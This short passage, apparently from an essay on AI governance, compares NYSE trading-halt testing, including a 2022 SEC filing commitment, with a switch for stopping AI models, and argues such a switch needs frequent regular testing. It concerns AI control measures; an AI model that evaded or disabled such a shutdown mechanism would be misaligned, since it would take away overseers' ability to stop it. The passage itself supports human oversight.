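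Regular testing can find some of these faults before a crisis. In a 2022 filing with the SEC, the NYSE committed to joining every industry-wide test of the halts and to reporting, with the other exchanges, on any halts that occur. A switch for stopping AI models would need the same regular testing, and probably more of it, because the models would keep changing.
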